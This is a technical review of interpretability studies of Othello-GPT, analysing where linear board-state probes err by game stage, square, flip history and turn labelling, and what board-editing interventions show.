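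For the true labels, Cao and colleagues replay each game to determine whose turn it is, which avoids mislabelling discs after a forfeited turn. They also found that the public file of games they used had been sorted alphabetically and cut off at a fixed size, so games that open with E6 make up 10.8% of it instead of the 25% that the board's symmetry implies. Differences between squares in such a file could come from which games it includes.

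The columns are also correlated, which makes simple comparisons misleading. Discs with many past flips appear mostly late in the game. Suppose flips have no effect on errors, and the error rate is 0.5% in the first half of a game and 1.5% in the second. If 70% of the rows for rarely flipped discs come from the first half, their average error rate is 0.8%. If only 10% of the rows for often-flipped discs come from the first half, their average error rate is 1.4%. The rate for often-flipped discs is nearly double, entirely because more of their rows come from late in the game.

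The labels cause a similar problem because freshly flipped discs are always "theirs". A probe slightly biased towards that label would do well on them for a reason unrelated to flips. The fair comparison is with other discs labelled "theirs" on the same square at the same move number.

Cao and colleagues used this kind of matching in their own experiment. They picked moves that flip exactly one disc and paired each with another legal move from the same position that doesn't flip that disc. The two branches therefore have the same history, move number, player who moved and player to move next. In the strictest version, neither the alternative move nor any disc it flips is on any of the eight lines running out from the first move's flipped disc. They took 40 such pairs at each of 25 move numbers because they considered move number the strongest nuisance variable.

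An analyst of remaining errors can't always match cases this closely. The 59 move numbers and 64 squares make 3,776 combinations, so 15,000 errors average about four per combination, before any division by label or flip history. Grouping neighbouring move numbers and symmetrical squares would help, as would a regression that estimates the effect of each variable with the others held constant. Some combinations of a disc's age and flip count never occur, and no method can separate the two effects there. For example, a disc can flip at most once per move, so one that Black placed two moves ago cannot have flipped five times.

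## Errors by stage of the game

Nanda and colleagues plotted the accuracy of their linear probes at each move and found that it drops in the endgame. They also found that the share of positions in which no layer's probe gets all 64 squares right grows as the game goes on. Some of this decline would occur even if the network tracked every disc equally well from start to finish, because a fuller board has more discs to get wrong.

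### How much decline to expect

After k moves the board holds k + 4 discs. Suppose a probe misreads each disc with the same probability e throughout the game and never misreads an empty square. Then

accuracy per square = 1 − e × (k + 4) / 64

exact-board rate = (1 − e)ᵏ⁺⁴

The second formula also assumes that errors on different discs are independent. With e = 0.75%, the estimate for the best published probe, the formulas give these values:

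| Moves played | Discs | Accuracy per square | Exact-board rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 99.8% | 90% |
| 30 | 34 | 99.6% | 77% |
| 50 | 54 | 99.4% | 67% |
| 59 | 63 | 99.3% | 62% |

Between moves 10 and 50, the share of boards with at least one error rises from 10% to 33%, although the probe is no less accurate on any single disc. This increase is therefore weak evidence that the network's representation of the board gets worse as the game goes on. The count by Nanda and colleagues is also more lenient than the table, because it accepts a board if the probe at any one layer reads it correctly.

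An analyst could test whether accuracy declines during the game by dividing the errors at each move number by the number of discs on the board. If the errors per disc rise, the growing number of discs does not fully explain the extra errors.

The network's predictions suggest that the error rate per disc rises during the game. Cao and colleagues measured how much probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves, averaged over 1,000 games. This probability increases with move number and reaches 7.1% at move 58. The network's top choice can still be legal almost every time, because an illegal square can receive some probability without ranking first. A constant error rate per disc would cause part of the increase, since late moves tend to depend on longer lines of discs. It seems unlikely to account for the full 7.1%, but checking this would require the error rate per disc at each move.

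### Moves before boards

If the network first works out the board and then derives the legal moves from it, the board should be correct at an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this in each position by finding two layers:

- For the board, they applied each layer's linear probe and noted the earliest layer at which all 64 squares were right.
- For the moves, they applied the unembedding, the matrix that normally turns the final vector into a score for each move, to every layer. If the position had N legal moves, they noted the earliest layer at which the N highest scores belonged to exactly those moves.

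After Black's first move, for example, White always has three legal replies, so the top three scores must belong to those three squares.

Early in the game, the board is usually correct at an earlier layer than the legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves are sometimes correct first, and this becomes more common as the game goes on. These "moves first" cases are not remaining errors, because they include only positions where the probe reads the whole board correctly at some later layer. Nanda and colleagues separately count the boards that the probe misreads at every layer.

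The comparison depends on numbering the layers for boards and moves in the same way, and the published accuracies for relative labels appear to be listed one layer too low. A second set of probes supports this. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer model and report accuracies of 90.8%, 94.8%, 97.1% and 98.3% at layers 1 to 4. Nanda and colleagues report almost the same four figures for layers 0 to 3. If the same numbering error affected only the boards in the comparison, they would seem to be ready one layer too early. Correcting it would make the moves come first more often, so the error could not account for the finding.

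The board test may be too strict, because a single misread disc in a far corner can delay when the board counts as correct without affecting any legal move. Nanda and colleagues therefore tried two looser versions. One requires only 90% of the squares to be right, which allows up to six errors. The other requires only the "minimum set" of squares that make each legal move playable, such as the discs a move would trap and the disc at the far end of the line. Both versions show the same trend. The minimum-set result is more informative, because errors on irrelevant squares can't have caused it.

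Part of the trend may come from the way the tests work. Finding the legal moves gets easier as empty squares run out. After 59 moves only one square is empty, and if a sixtieth move follows, it must go there. The network can predict that move without representing any colours. It only needs to represent which squares are occupied, which it does almost perfectly after the first attention step.

Colours matter less a few moves earlier too. Take an empty corner whose row, column and diagonal are otherwise full. A move there is legal along one of these lines if the neighbouring disc is the opponent's and at least one disc further along belongs to the player. There are no gaps to interrupt the line, so the exact pattern of the remaining discs doesn't matter. If each disc were equally likely to be either colour, a full line of seven discs would allow the move with probability

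½ × (1 − 1/2⁶) = 49%

and at least one of the three lines would allow it 87% of the time. Real boards are less random than this, but simply treating every empty square as legal would often work late in the game. Nanda and colleagues make a similar point when they note that every empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move.

The board test gets harder as the game goes on. The no-flip baseline gets about 35% of discs wrong on average. At that rate, it would make about five errors after 10 moves and pass the 90% test, but it would make about 19 errors after 50 moves and fail.

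A useful control would be to apply the rule "every empty square is legal" to the same positions. Where the rule is correct, it is unsurprising that the legal moves appear before the board state. The positions where it fails would show whether the network has a less obvious way of finding legal moves.

Separate evidence indicates that some information about legal moves is available in early layers. When Nanda and colleagues applied the unembedding after the first block, the top-scoring move was legal 78.5% of the time. If probes at that layer are about 91% accurate per square and their errors are independent, they would get every square right on only about one board in 500. Finding one legal move is much easier than finding all of them, but the network can evidently do it without first computing the whole board.

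### Does the network need the whole board late in the game?

Nanda and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the drop in board accuracy late in the game, but do not choose between them. The network may not compute the full board because simpler features, such as whether an empty square is surrounded by the player's own discs, are enough to find the legal moves. Or it may be unable to compute the board reliably at that stage, and so have learned another way to find the moves.

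Under both explanations, late predictions might no longer depend on the board. To check, Nanda and colleagues ran their intervention on 1,000 positions after move 30. They pushed the residual stream at every layer towards a different board, then compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on that board. The network made an average of 0.112 errors, counting both missing and wrongly included moves, against 1.988 without the intervention. In their main test of changing a disc's colour, the figures were 0.10 and 2.723. The intervention removed 94% of the errors late in the game and 96% in the main test.

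This rules out the idea that shortcuts have replaced the board in the second half of the game. It doesn't settle which explanation is right, because the network can still use the board under either one. The sample also starts soon after move 30, when the moves seldom come before the board, so it may include few of the positions that prompted the question. And the intervention makes large changes to the stored board at every layer, so the network's response doesn't show how much it relies on the board without intervention.

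Nanda and colleagues suggest that both routes could coexist, with simple circuits in the early layers producing a first estimate of the legal moves and later layers correcting it using the board. That would fit both the order in which boards and moves appear and the success of the intervention.

Hazineh and colleagues found seemingly contrary evidence. They took a position with two possible next moves, gave the network one of them, and edited a single layer so that the probe read the board that the other move would have produced. They then used cosine similarity to measure how much closer the edit brought the network's scores to those it gives after the other move. Averaged over 50 games, the edit worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They suggest that late in the game the network might rely only on "surface statistics", because far fewer continuations remain.

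The same three researchers, Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang, had given a different reason in another report on this experiment, *Probing Emergent World Representations in Transformer Networks*. They suspected that the effect of game length came from comparing score vectors with many legal moves to vectors with few, rather than from the model.

A rough calculation supports that suspicion. In the games that Nanda examined for his 2023 post, legal moves had log probabilities of about −2 and illegal ones about −11. Using these as the scores for 60 possible moves:

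| Stage | Legal moves on each board | Legal on both boards | Similarity before the edit | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 10 | 7 | 0.960 | 0.040 |
| Later | 2 | 1 | 0.988 | 0.012 |

A perfect edit would look more than three times as effective in the earlier position because the two score vectors start out less alike. These numbers would change if the true scores differed from log probabilities by a constant, but the example still shows that the measure can't be compared across stages of the game. Counting wrong moves, as Nanda and colleagues did, avoids this problem, so their result deserves more weight.

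*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) gives some support to the idea that the network needs the board less late in the game. The paper distinguishes a feature's direct use, in the prediction at the current position, from its "pre-cached" use, in predictions at later positions. For the four central squares and the twelve around them, direct use generally becomes less important relative to pre-cached use as the game goes on, so the colours of these squares may matter less for choosing the next move. The support is indirect because the study used a smaller, six-layer model and did not connect this result to probe errors.

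Errors on discs that have no bearing on the legal moves would not explain the increase in illegal moves. Some late errors therefore probably reflect a failure to compute something the network needs, though that could be whose turn it is rather than the colour of a disc. The two explanations may each account for some of the errors, and comparing error rates on relevant and irrelevant discs at the same move number would help to separate them.

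### Forfeited turns and reversed labels

Some of the late decline could also come from labels assigned by whether the move number is odd or even, since a single unmarked pass reverses them. For example, if White has to pass after move 51, all 55 discs on the board get the wrong label.

Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, points out this complication and says that passes happen particularly in endgames. He trained a replica of Othello-GPT and labelled each board from the point of view of the player who was really about to move. Other researchers describe different rules:

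| Work | Rule for relative labels | After one unmarked pass |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda | black and white labels, with separate probes for odd and even moves | uses the probe for the wrong player |
| Nanda and colleagues | odd and even moves | labels reversed |
| Lee and colleagues | odd and even moves | labels reversed |
| Chiu and colleagues | strict alternation of players | labels reversed |
| Baldwin | player about to move | labels correct |
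| Garg | player about to move | labels correct |
| Cao and colleagues | player about to move, found by replaying the game | labels correct |

The table follows the published descriptions, and the code could contain corrections that they omit. The problem also disappears if each pass takes up a place in the move list, because the players then alternate strictly. *MetaOthello*, for instance, includes a pass among the possible moves in its definition of a game. The vocabularies that Nanda and Baldwin describe both have a token for passing. But Baldwin also explains that a pass lets one colour place two discs in a row, so the length of the list doesn't always show whose turn it is, which would be true only if the lists left passes out. The token may therefore never appear in a game, which would fit Garg's report that the input does not mark passes.

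Reversed labels would matter only if the network tracks whose turn it really is. Baldwin trained a probe to identify the next player and got more than 99% accuracy on his replica. That doesn't settle the question, because if fewer than 1% of positions have a reversed turn, a probe could reach 99% using only whether the move number is odd or even. The relevant figure is the probe's accuracy in positions that follow a pass.

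The high overall accuracy of the probes limits how much damage reversed labels can have done. Chiu and colleagues used all 59 positions from each game to train their probes, which reached 99.5% accuracy. If they also scored all 59, the probes made an average of 19 errors per game. A pass after move 50, with no second pass to restore the order, would reverse the labels of 585 discs over the remaining positions:

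54 + 55 + … + 63 = 585

Even if reversed labels caused every error, only about 3% of games could contain such a pass. A pass after move 57 reverses 186 labels, so it could occur in at most 10% of games. If passes are more common than this, either the code handles them in a way the report does not describe, or the network does not track whose turn it really is.

Within these limits, passes could still visibly affect accuracy in the last few moves. If 2% of positions after move 55 had reversed labels, accuracy there would fall by 1.8 percentage points. A constant error rate of 0.75% per disc would lower it by only 0.7 points.

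One comparison suggests that reversed labels have only a small effect overall. Cao and colleagues use labels based on the real player to move and get 99.48% accuracy at layer 7, while Nanda and colleagues get 99.6% with odd and even labels. If reversed labels caused many of the errors, correct labels should have given higher accuracy. But the two groups used different probes and test games, which could hide a modest effect.

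Reversed labels also can't explain why legal moves sometimes appear at an earlier layer than the correct board. That finding requires the probe to read the whole board correctly at some layer. A board with reversed labels would normally fail at every layer, so it would be counted among the boards that are never read correctly. It would also fail the 90% version of the test, because after 50 moves only the ten empty squares would match.

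Passes may therefore cause some late errors, but no published result shows that they do. This could be tested by replaying the games, assigning labels by the real player to move, and plotting accuracy again. Reversed labels can also be recognized in existing results, because nearly every disc is wrong, nearly every empty square is right, and swapping "mine" with "theirs" corrects the board.

If the network itself tracked the turn incorrectly after a pass, it would start to predict moves that are legal for the other player. Cao and colleagues already treat such moves as a separate class of illegal move, so comparing how often they occur before and after passes would test for this error directly.

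### The opening

The first few moves have different problems. One is that the residual stream vector is unusually long at the first move, as Nanda found. A linear probe multiplies this vector by fixed weights, so its large values can produce large scores and make a wrong answer look very certain.

The first position's vector may be unusually long because later positions use it for something other than the board. Hazineh and colleagues classified more than a quarter of the attention patterns in the last two blocks as attending only to the first move. Chiu and colleagues mention evidence that heads may do this by default when they are inactive, but nobody has shown that this is why the vector is so long.

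Black has only four possible first moves, and the vector at the first position depends only on that move, so each layer produces just four different vectors there. If the probe misreads one square for one of these moves, the same mistake recurs in about a quarter of random games. In 1,000 games, that would be roughly 250 errors, which should not be counted as separate failures because they all come from the same vector.

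Nanda and colleagues found that in the opening, the board and the legal moves are sometimes both correct at the first layer. They suggest that the network may have memorised these positions, which is plausible for a short stretch of the game. There are 56 possible sequences of three moves, 55,092 of seven and about 24.6 million of ten. In 20 million training games, a seven-move sequence therefore appears about 360 times on average, and a ten-move sequence less than once.

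Early boards are also easy to compute because few discs have flipped. A correct board at the first layer therefore does not prove memorisation. Li and colleagues guarded against memorised move lists by removing part of the game tree from a training set. They note that the remaining games could still reach some of the same boards by different sequences, but the network receives only the moves. Even if the network memorises openings, most sequences longer than about ten moves are new to it, so it cannot retrieve from memory the boards on which most of the remaining errors occur.

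## Errors by square and by flip history

Late-game boards differ from openings in how often their discs have flipped, and the rules of Othello make flips far more common on some squares than on others. A disc flips only when opposing discs enclose it on both sides along a line. A corner disc never flips because no line has squares on both sides of it. A disc elsewhere on an edge can flip only along that edge. A disc on any of the 36 interior squares can flip along its row, its column and two diagonals.

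| Square | Lines along which its disc can flip | Squares from which a move can flip it | Pairs of squares that can enclose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (corner) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 (edge, beside a corner) | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| A4 (edge, near the middle) | 1 | 7 | 12 |
| B2 (interior, diagonal to a corner) | 4 | 21 | 19 |
| D4 (centre) | 4 | 24 | 45 |

B2 and D4 each lie on four lines, but B2 is so close to two edges that far fewer pairs of discs can enclose it. D4 has also held a disc since the start, so that disc has had more chances to flip. An edge disc can flip at most six times, because each flip requires a new disc on the same edge, and at least one other disc must already be there before the first flip.

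If missed flips cause most of the remaining errors, the error rate should be highest for discs in the centre and close to zero for discs in the corners. A corner disc can never be flipped, so the no-flip baseline is always correct for that square. The network only needs to represent who played there, and its first attention layer can already supply that.

Testing whether flips affect errors requires comparing errors per disc rather than accuracy per square. Suppose a probe misreads 0.75% of discs on every square, regardless of flips, and never misreads an empty square. It would score 99.25% on a centre square, which is never empty, and 99.85% on a corner that holds a disc in a fifth of positions. The centre square would have five times as many errors as the corner, even though flips had no effect.

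The neighbouring squares give a finer measure of how exposed a disc has been to flips. Wong notes that a disc with only one occupied neighbour can't have flipped. More generally, a disc can have flipped along a line only if both of its neighbours on that line are now occupied, since discs never leave the board. Counting those lines gives a number from 0 to 4 for every disc. An analyst could then separate the effect of flips from the effect of location by comparing discs on the same square that have different counts.

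### Corners

The only published remark about accuracy on a particular kind of square seems to contradict the prediction. Nanda trained a probe on positions with Black to move and applied it to positions with White to move, swapping "mine" and "theirs". The probe worked fairly well but was less accurate on the corners. He measured this on the middle 50 positions of 100 games.

This tested whether a probe trained on one player's turns also works on the other's. A transferred probe isn't good enough for its mistakes to count as remaining errors, and its mistakes on corners could arise without any failure in the network. Nanda notes that corners are usually empty, which could lower the accuracy in at least three ways.

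One explanation involves the probe's constant term. Corners are usually empty, so a probe does better if it has a bias towards "empty". The linear probes described earlier have no separate constant term, so they have to get this bias from something constant in the residual stream. The signal for whose turn it is stays the same across positions with Black to move, so the probe can use it. On White's turns that signal reverses, and so does the bias.

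For example, suppose the evidence from the board favours "empty" by 1.5 and the bias adds 2. The total on Black's turns is 3.5, and the probe correctly classifies the corner as empty. On White's turns the total is −0.5, and the probe classifies it as occupied. Squares that are full about half the time need little bias, so they would lose less accuracy in the transfer. A probe trained on both players' turns would not have this problem.

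A second possibility is that the probe uses neighbouring squares. Nanda notes that a corner can fill only after at least one of its neighbours has. Wong found that his probes' directions overlap for squares on the same line, and he gives A1 and B2 as squares that often share a colour. When Black plays A1 and captures along the diagonal, B2 turns black too. If White later flips B2 along its row, a probe that relies partly on B2 may misread A1, even though a corner disc can never be flipped.

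The third is chance. A corner disc keeps its colour for the rest of the game, so 100 games contain at most 100 separate discs on any one corner. If the probe misreads a corner disc placed around move 30, it can repeat the mistake on about 12 of White's turns. This is about 0.5% of the 2,500 test positions with White to move, which is as large as the overall error rate of the best probes. A few games with repeated mistakes like this could therefore make a corner look difficult.

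Small training sets also make corners harder to read. If a corner held a disc in a fifth of Garg's roughly 4,700 training positions, its probe would have had fewer than 1,000 examples of a disc there.

### Maps of the board by layer

Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, mapped which squares different layers represent most prominently. They trained their own eight-layer model of the same width on random games, then trained sparse autoencoders on its residual stream. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

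For each layer and each of ten random seeds, they selected the 50 features that best identified the contents of a square. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a feature is stronger in a random case where the square has the given content than in a random case where it doesn't. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and they required at least 0.7. They then counted how often each square appeared among the selected features.

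Corners and edges were most prominent in the map for layer 1. In layers 2 and 4, central squares became prominent, along with edge squares. Du and colleagues suggest that the model learns the shape of the board first and may later follow the central discs, which flip often. This order fits the rules of Othello, because a corner disc never flips, so the model could compute its colour within one block.

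The maps count features rather than errors. A square could have many features and still be hard to read, or have a single feature that is always right. Du and colleagues also mapped the number of MLP neurons whose weights were at least weakly aligned with a linear probe for "my colour" (a cosine similarity above 0.2). These maps showed no clear pattern across the squares.

They also looked for features that identify stable discs, which can't flip again. Such features would matter here because the network could stop tracking a disc once it was stable. They found most of them in layers 2 to 4, but these features could simply be detecting occupied corners, since a corner disc is always stable. One feature in layer 2 had an AUROC of 0.95 for A8, then 0.91, 0.89 and 0.88 for B8, C8 and D8. A feature that only detected a disc on A8 would produce this kind of decline, because their labelling rule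 counts an edge disc as stable when it is next to a stable disc.

As Du and colleagues describe it, their stability rule also ignores colour. A white disc on A2 beside a black disc on A1 would count as stable, although Black could flip it by playing A3. They acknowledge that their stability features varied between seeds and might represent arrangements of corner and edge discs rather than stability.

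The main studies do not map probe errors by square. Li et al., Nanda et al., Lee et al., Cao et al. and Du et al. all report board accuracy as an average over squares. Garg fits a separate probe for each square but pools the results. The prediction that probes make the most errors on interior discs and the fewest on corner discs is therefore untested.

The board's symmetry would make the test easier. Turning the board by 180 degrees or reflecting it in either long diagonal leaves the starting position unchanged, so the 64 squares fall into 20 groups whose members should behave alike in random games. The roughly 15,000 errors expected from 1,000 games would average about 750 per group. Because the squares in a group are equivalent under the rules, any large difference in their error rates would have to come from the network, the probe or a skewed sample of games.

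### Discs that flip on the current move

Nanda and colleagues also trained a linear probe to identify which discs had flipped on the latest move. They trained it in the same way as their board probes, using the labels "flipped" and "not flipped".

They reported F1 scores instead of accuracy because few discs flip on any one move. Suppose a move flips two discs. A probe that always answered "not flipped" would be right on 62 of 64 squares, or 96.9%, without detecting any flips. The F1 score ignores the squares that a probe correctly leaves unmarked:

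precision = true flips marked / all squares marked

recall = true flips marked / all true flips

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The probe that never marks a flip has a recall of zero and scores zero.

| Layer as printed | Probable layer | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 74.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 85.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 91.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 94.8 |
| 4 | 5 | 96.4 |
| 5 | 6 | 97.1 |
| 6 | 7 | 96.8 |
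| 7 | 8 | 96.3 |

The printed layer numbers are probably one too low, because 74.8% looks too high for the embedding. The same paper's layer numbers for its relative-label probes also seem to be one too low.

If precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 97.1% means the probe misses about three of every hundred true flips and reports about three that didn't happen. With two flips per move, that is roughly one wrong square in every nine boards. Accuracy rises only from 98.4% to 99.8% between layers, so reporting it instead of F1 would have hidden most of the improvement.

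The 3% of flips that this probe misses can't be compared directly with the roughly 1% of discs that a board probe misreads. The correct board label is "them" whether a disc has just flipped or already belonged to the opponent, but the flip probe has to distinguish these cases. It could therefore miss a flip on a disc that the board probe reads correctly. Researchers would need to apply both probes to the same discs to find out how often they fail together.

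Subtracting the flipped direction changes the moves the network predicts, so the flip information affects its output. Probes can also read other traces of recent change. Wong trained a probe on his 6×6 replica to read the board as it stood before the latest move, and it was almost as accurate as his probe for the current board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* reuses the flip probe and adds one for the square just played, so together the two probes cover every square that changes on a move.

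Cao and colleagues tested directly whether the board reading changes when a disc flips. In their matched pairs, one move flips a single disc and the other leaves it alone. Their reading for that disc was the probe's score for "mine" minus its score for "theirs", before the softmax. The readings after the two moves differed by 13.98 on average (95% interval 13.86 to 14.10). If the two readings are equally far from zero on opposite sides, each gives odds of about 1,100 to 1 in favour of the right colour.

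An average could hide some failures, but the narrow interval limits how many. With 1,000 pairs, the interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.9, so at most about 2% of pairs could have shown no shift, even if all the others had shifted by the same amount. The error rate on newly flipped discs could therefore still be twice the overall rate, or well below it.

The experiment is also limited to moves 10 to 34 and captures of one disc, and most of its games were in the probe's training data. Cao and colleagues present the result as evidence about the geometry of the representation, not about how well the probe generalises.

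### Time since the last change

Li and colleagues grouped squares by how many moves each had been in its current state, then measured the accuracy of nonlinear probes with different numbers of hidden units on each group. With a moderate number of hidden units, accuracy rose and then fell the longer a square had been in its current state.

They concluded that the network goes through a "period of uncertainty" before it updates a square, and that it later loses what it had represented. Both are possible, but the experiment can't establish either, partly because it used absolute labels, which a probe with few hidden units recovers badly.

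If such a probe is 90% accurate, it misreads 10% of squares, whereas the best linear probe with relative labels misreads only 0.4% on the same network. At least 96% of the weaker probe's errors would then be on squares that the better probe reads correctly. The curve could therefore mainly show when the signal is strong enough for a weak probe to decode.

The mix of squares also changes along the curve. No square can have held its state for 40 moves until 40 moves have passed, so the longest durations come only from late positions, where accuracy is lower anyway. After 30 moves, every empty square has been empty for exactly 30 moves, while the discs have a wide range of ages. If the plot includes empty squares, which are much easier to read than discs, their share changes with duration.

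At each position in the move sequence, Othello-GPT can attend to all earlier positions, including the move that last changed a disc. It doesn't carry a single, fading board from move to move. "Forgetting" an old disc would therefore mean failing to bring that information forward or combining it wrongly with later moves, even if the information is still intact at an earlier position.

A linear probe with relative labels would give a cleaner test if the analyst accounts for a regularity in the labels. A disc that has just been placed or flipped is always "theirs". If the next move leaves it alone, it becomes "mine", and after another move it is "theirs" again. So a disc is "theirs" when an even number of moves has passed since it last changed and "mine" when the number is odd, except for starting discs that have not yet flipped and after forfeited turns. In the sample game, D5 flips on Black's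 first move and is "theirs", "mine" and "theirs" after moves one, two and three.

Discs that last changed on this move are labelled "theirs" and those that last changed one move ago are labelled "mine", so comparing their error rates would mix the effect of time with any difference between the labels. Comparing discs that last changed zero, two and four moves ago avoids this, because all of them are "theirs". At a given move number, delayed updating would raise the error rate for the newest changes, and forgetting would raise it for the oldest. No one has published this comparison.

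### "Mine" and "theirs"

Wong's replication suggests that some labels may be harder to predict than others. He trained separate yes-or-no probes for "theirs", "mine" and "empty" on his 6×6 model. The "theirs" probe was about five percentage points more accurate than the "mine" probe, which he equates to 1.8 of the 36 squares. He thinks this is probably because the disc just played and any discs it captured must be "theirs".

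He does not say which layer the five-point gap comes from, and it can't describe the most accurate board state read from his model. His three-way probe was more than 98% accurate at its best layers, so using its output to answer "is this square mine?" would give the wrong answer on fewer than 2% of squares, too few to produce a five-point gap. His best colour probe was right on 99.1% of discs. Even if all its mistakes fell on discs labelled "mine", accuracy on the two labels would differ by only about two points.

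The gap must therefore come from earlier layers, from an average over layers, or from the yes-or-no probes being weaker than the three-way one. His explanation fits the early layers best, because the embedding already contains the latest move, so a probe can immediately mark that square as "theirs". But a disc that has just become "theirs" can't be "mine", so it isn't clear why this information would help one probe so much more than the other.

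If a three-way probe's only errors are confusing "my" discs with "their" discs, it will be equally accurate on whether a square is "mine" and whether it is "theirs", because each error makes both answers wrong. To find out which kind of disc the probe misreads more often, an analyst should measure recall for each label, which is the share of "my" discs that the probe reads as "mine" and the share of "their" discs that it reads as "theirs".

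Recall could differ simply because "theirs" is the more common label. A move that flips f discs gives the player who made it f + 1 discs and takes f from the opponent. If every move flips f discs, "their" discs outnumber "my" discs by an average of f + ½. Before the moves that Cao and colleagues studied, the player about to move had 11.9 discs on average and the opponent had 14.1, so 54% of discs were "theirs".

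When a probe's classification of a disc is uncertain, it will tend to output "theirs", which raises recall for that label and lowers it for "mine". This bias may not come from the network, and it could hide difficulty with recently flipped discs.

Yes-or-no accuracy instead favours "mine", because with those disc counts, always answering "no" would be right on 81% of squares for "mine" and 78% for "theirs". The imbalance therefore doesn't explain Wong's gap if he measured accuracy over all squares. None of the main probe studies reports errors separately for the two labels on the full-size network.

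### Repeated flips and long captures

A disc that has flipped many times is a different case from one that has just flipped. Nanda proposed following a centre square through a game in which its disc flips repeatedly, to see whether the colour the network represents for it changes from layer to layer, but he left this as an open project. None of the studies discussed here reports error rates by number of past flips.

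The two procedures described at the start, counting flips and finding the last change, predict different results. Suppose the network misses each flip independently with probability q. If it determines a disc's colour by counting flips, it is wrong whenever it has missed an odd number of them. After n flips, the probability of that is

½ × (1 − (1 − 2q)ⁿ)

If the network counts flips and has a q = 1% chance of error on each, its error rate is 1% after one flip, 4.8% after five and 9.1% after ten. If it instead finds the last change, only the most recent flips matter, and the error rate stays near 1% for any number of flips. A steep rise with the number of flips would be evidence for counting, but only if the discs compared are on similar squares at the same stage of the game. Otherwise, the discs with many flips would mostly be on centre squares and in late positions.

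Long captures could cause errors even when a disc has never flipped before. A move can flip up to six discs along one line. To work out a capture of one disc, the network has to correctly represent both that disc and the one at the far end of the line. For a capture of six, it has to represent seven discs correctly. If it got each disc right 99% of the time, independently, all the necessary discs would be right in 98% of one-disc captures but only 93% of six-disc captures.

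The available measurements aren't enough to test this. Nanda and colleagues' F1 scores combine captures of every length, and they count discs, so one missed capture of six discs counts the same as six missed captures of one. Cao and colleagues excluded captures of more than one disc. In one example of a longer capture in Nanda's post, a stripe of discs across the centre, the MLP layers contributed strongly to the colour reading, but the example doesn't give an error rate.

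A single move can also capture along several lines. Each flipped disc lies on only one of them, because the lines meet only at the new disc, so an extra line doesn't make any disc's flip harder to determine from the rules. The network may still be less accurate when it has to process several captures together. Comparing captures of the same length between moves that capture along one line and moves that capture along several would separate the effect of the number of lines from the effect of capture length.

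## Telling the probe's errors from the model's

Knowing which discs a probe misreads does not settle whether the probe or the network is at fault. Suppose a probe reads D4 as black when it is white. There are three possible explanations:

- **Probe error:** the network represents D4 as white, but the probe reads it wrongly.
- **Wrong board:** the network represents D4 as black, and the probe reads that correctly.
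- **Undecided square:** the network represents no definite colour for D4, and the probe, which has to choose one, picks the wrong one.

The simplest check for a probe error is to train a better probe. The best published probe of Othello-GPT probably gets right most of the squares that Garg's probe misreads, which would mean that Garg's probe caused those errors. If an error remains after a probe is given more training data and a hidden layer, the probe is less likely to be the cause, though the network could still hold the right colour in some other form.

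If the model represents a square's state ambiguously, the probe's scores for that square should be nearly tied. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that a disc's scores for "mine" and "theirs" typically differ by about 7 units. If a misread disc's scores differ by only 0.2, probes trained on different games would probably disagree about it. If the wrong score leads by 7 units, the error looks like a definite wrong value in the model. Poorly trained probes also produce near-ties, so this check is useful only with a good probe.

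To tell whether the network's own board is wrong, an analyst has to look at how the network uses it. If the misread square affects which moves are legal, the network's predicted moves can show which colour it used for that square.

### The test on a two-move game

After Black plays C5 and White plays C4, White has discs on C4, D4 and E4, and Black has discs on C5, D5 and E5. Black can play B3, C3, D3, E3 or F3. D3 is legal because it traps the white disc on D4 between the new disc and the black one on D5.

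If D4 were black, D3 would trap nothing and become illegal. But D4 could then be the far end of a line, so B4 would trap C4, and F4 would trap E4. The network learned to spread its probability evenly over the legal moves, so each explanation predicts different probabilities:

| Move | Network uses D4 as white (probe error) | Network uses D4 as black (wrong board) | Equal weight on both colours (undecided) |
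|---|---|---|---|
| B3, C3, E3, F3 | 20% each | 16.7% each | 18.3% each |
| D3 | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| B4, F4 | 0% each | 16.7% each | 8.3% each |

The informative moves are D3, B4 and F4. An undecided square might also give an inconsistent pattern, such as high probabilities for both D3 and B4. If the network represents every other square correctly, no colour of D4 makes both moves legal.

The same test would reveal a mistake about whose turn it is, because White's legal moves here would be B6, C6, D6, E6 and F6, none of which Black can play.

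The differences should be easy to measure, since legal moves were thousands of times as probable as illegal ones in the games that Nanda examined.

Predictions that match the misread board are strong evidence that the network used a wrong board, because a mistake made only by the probe would not affect them. Predictions that match the true board are weaker evidence of a probe error, because the network may have corrected D4 in a block after the one the probe reads, or found the legal moves by a shortcut that doesn't use D4's stored colour. If both boards have the same legal moves, the test can't distinguish them.

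None of the studies cited here has run this test on natural probe errors, meaning squares that a good probe misreads from unedited activations. The available evidence is indirect and comes mostly from interventions.

### What happens when researchers change the board

Li and colleagues chose positions in which changing one disc would change the set of legal moves. They then adjusted the residual stream until their nonlinear probe read the altered board:

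x′ = x − α × (gradient of the probe's loss for the altered board)

Here α sets the size of each step. They edited only the latest position, but repeated the edit at every layer from 4 to 8. They scored the predictions by counting missing and wrongly included moves.

Instead of taking gradient steps, Nanda and colleagues added the linear probe's direction for the square's new content once at each layer. They also tried erasing discs. In a third experiment, they subtracted the "flipped" direction for a disc that had just flipped, to see whether the network would predict moves as if the disc had not.

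| Intervention | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: change a colour | 2.68 | 0.12 | 96% |
| Li and colleagues: same, on boards no legal game can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 | 98% |
| Nanda and colleagues: change a colour | 2.72 | 0.10 | 96% |
| Nanda and colleagues: erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 | 99% |
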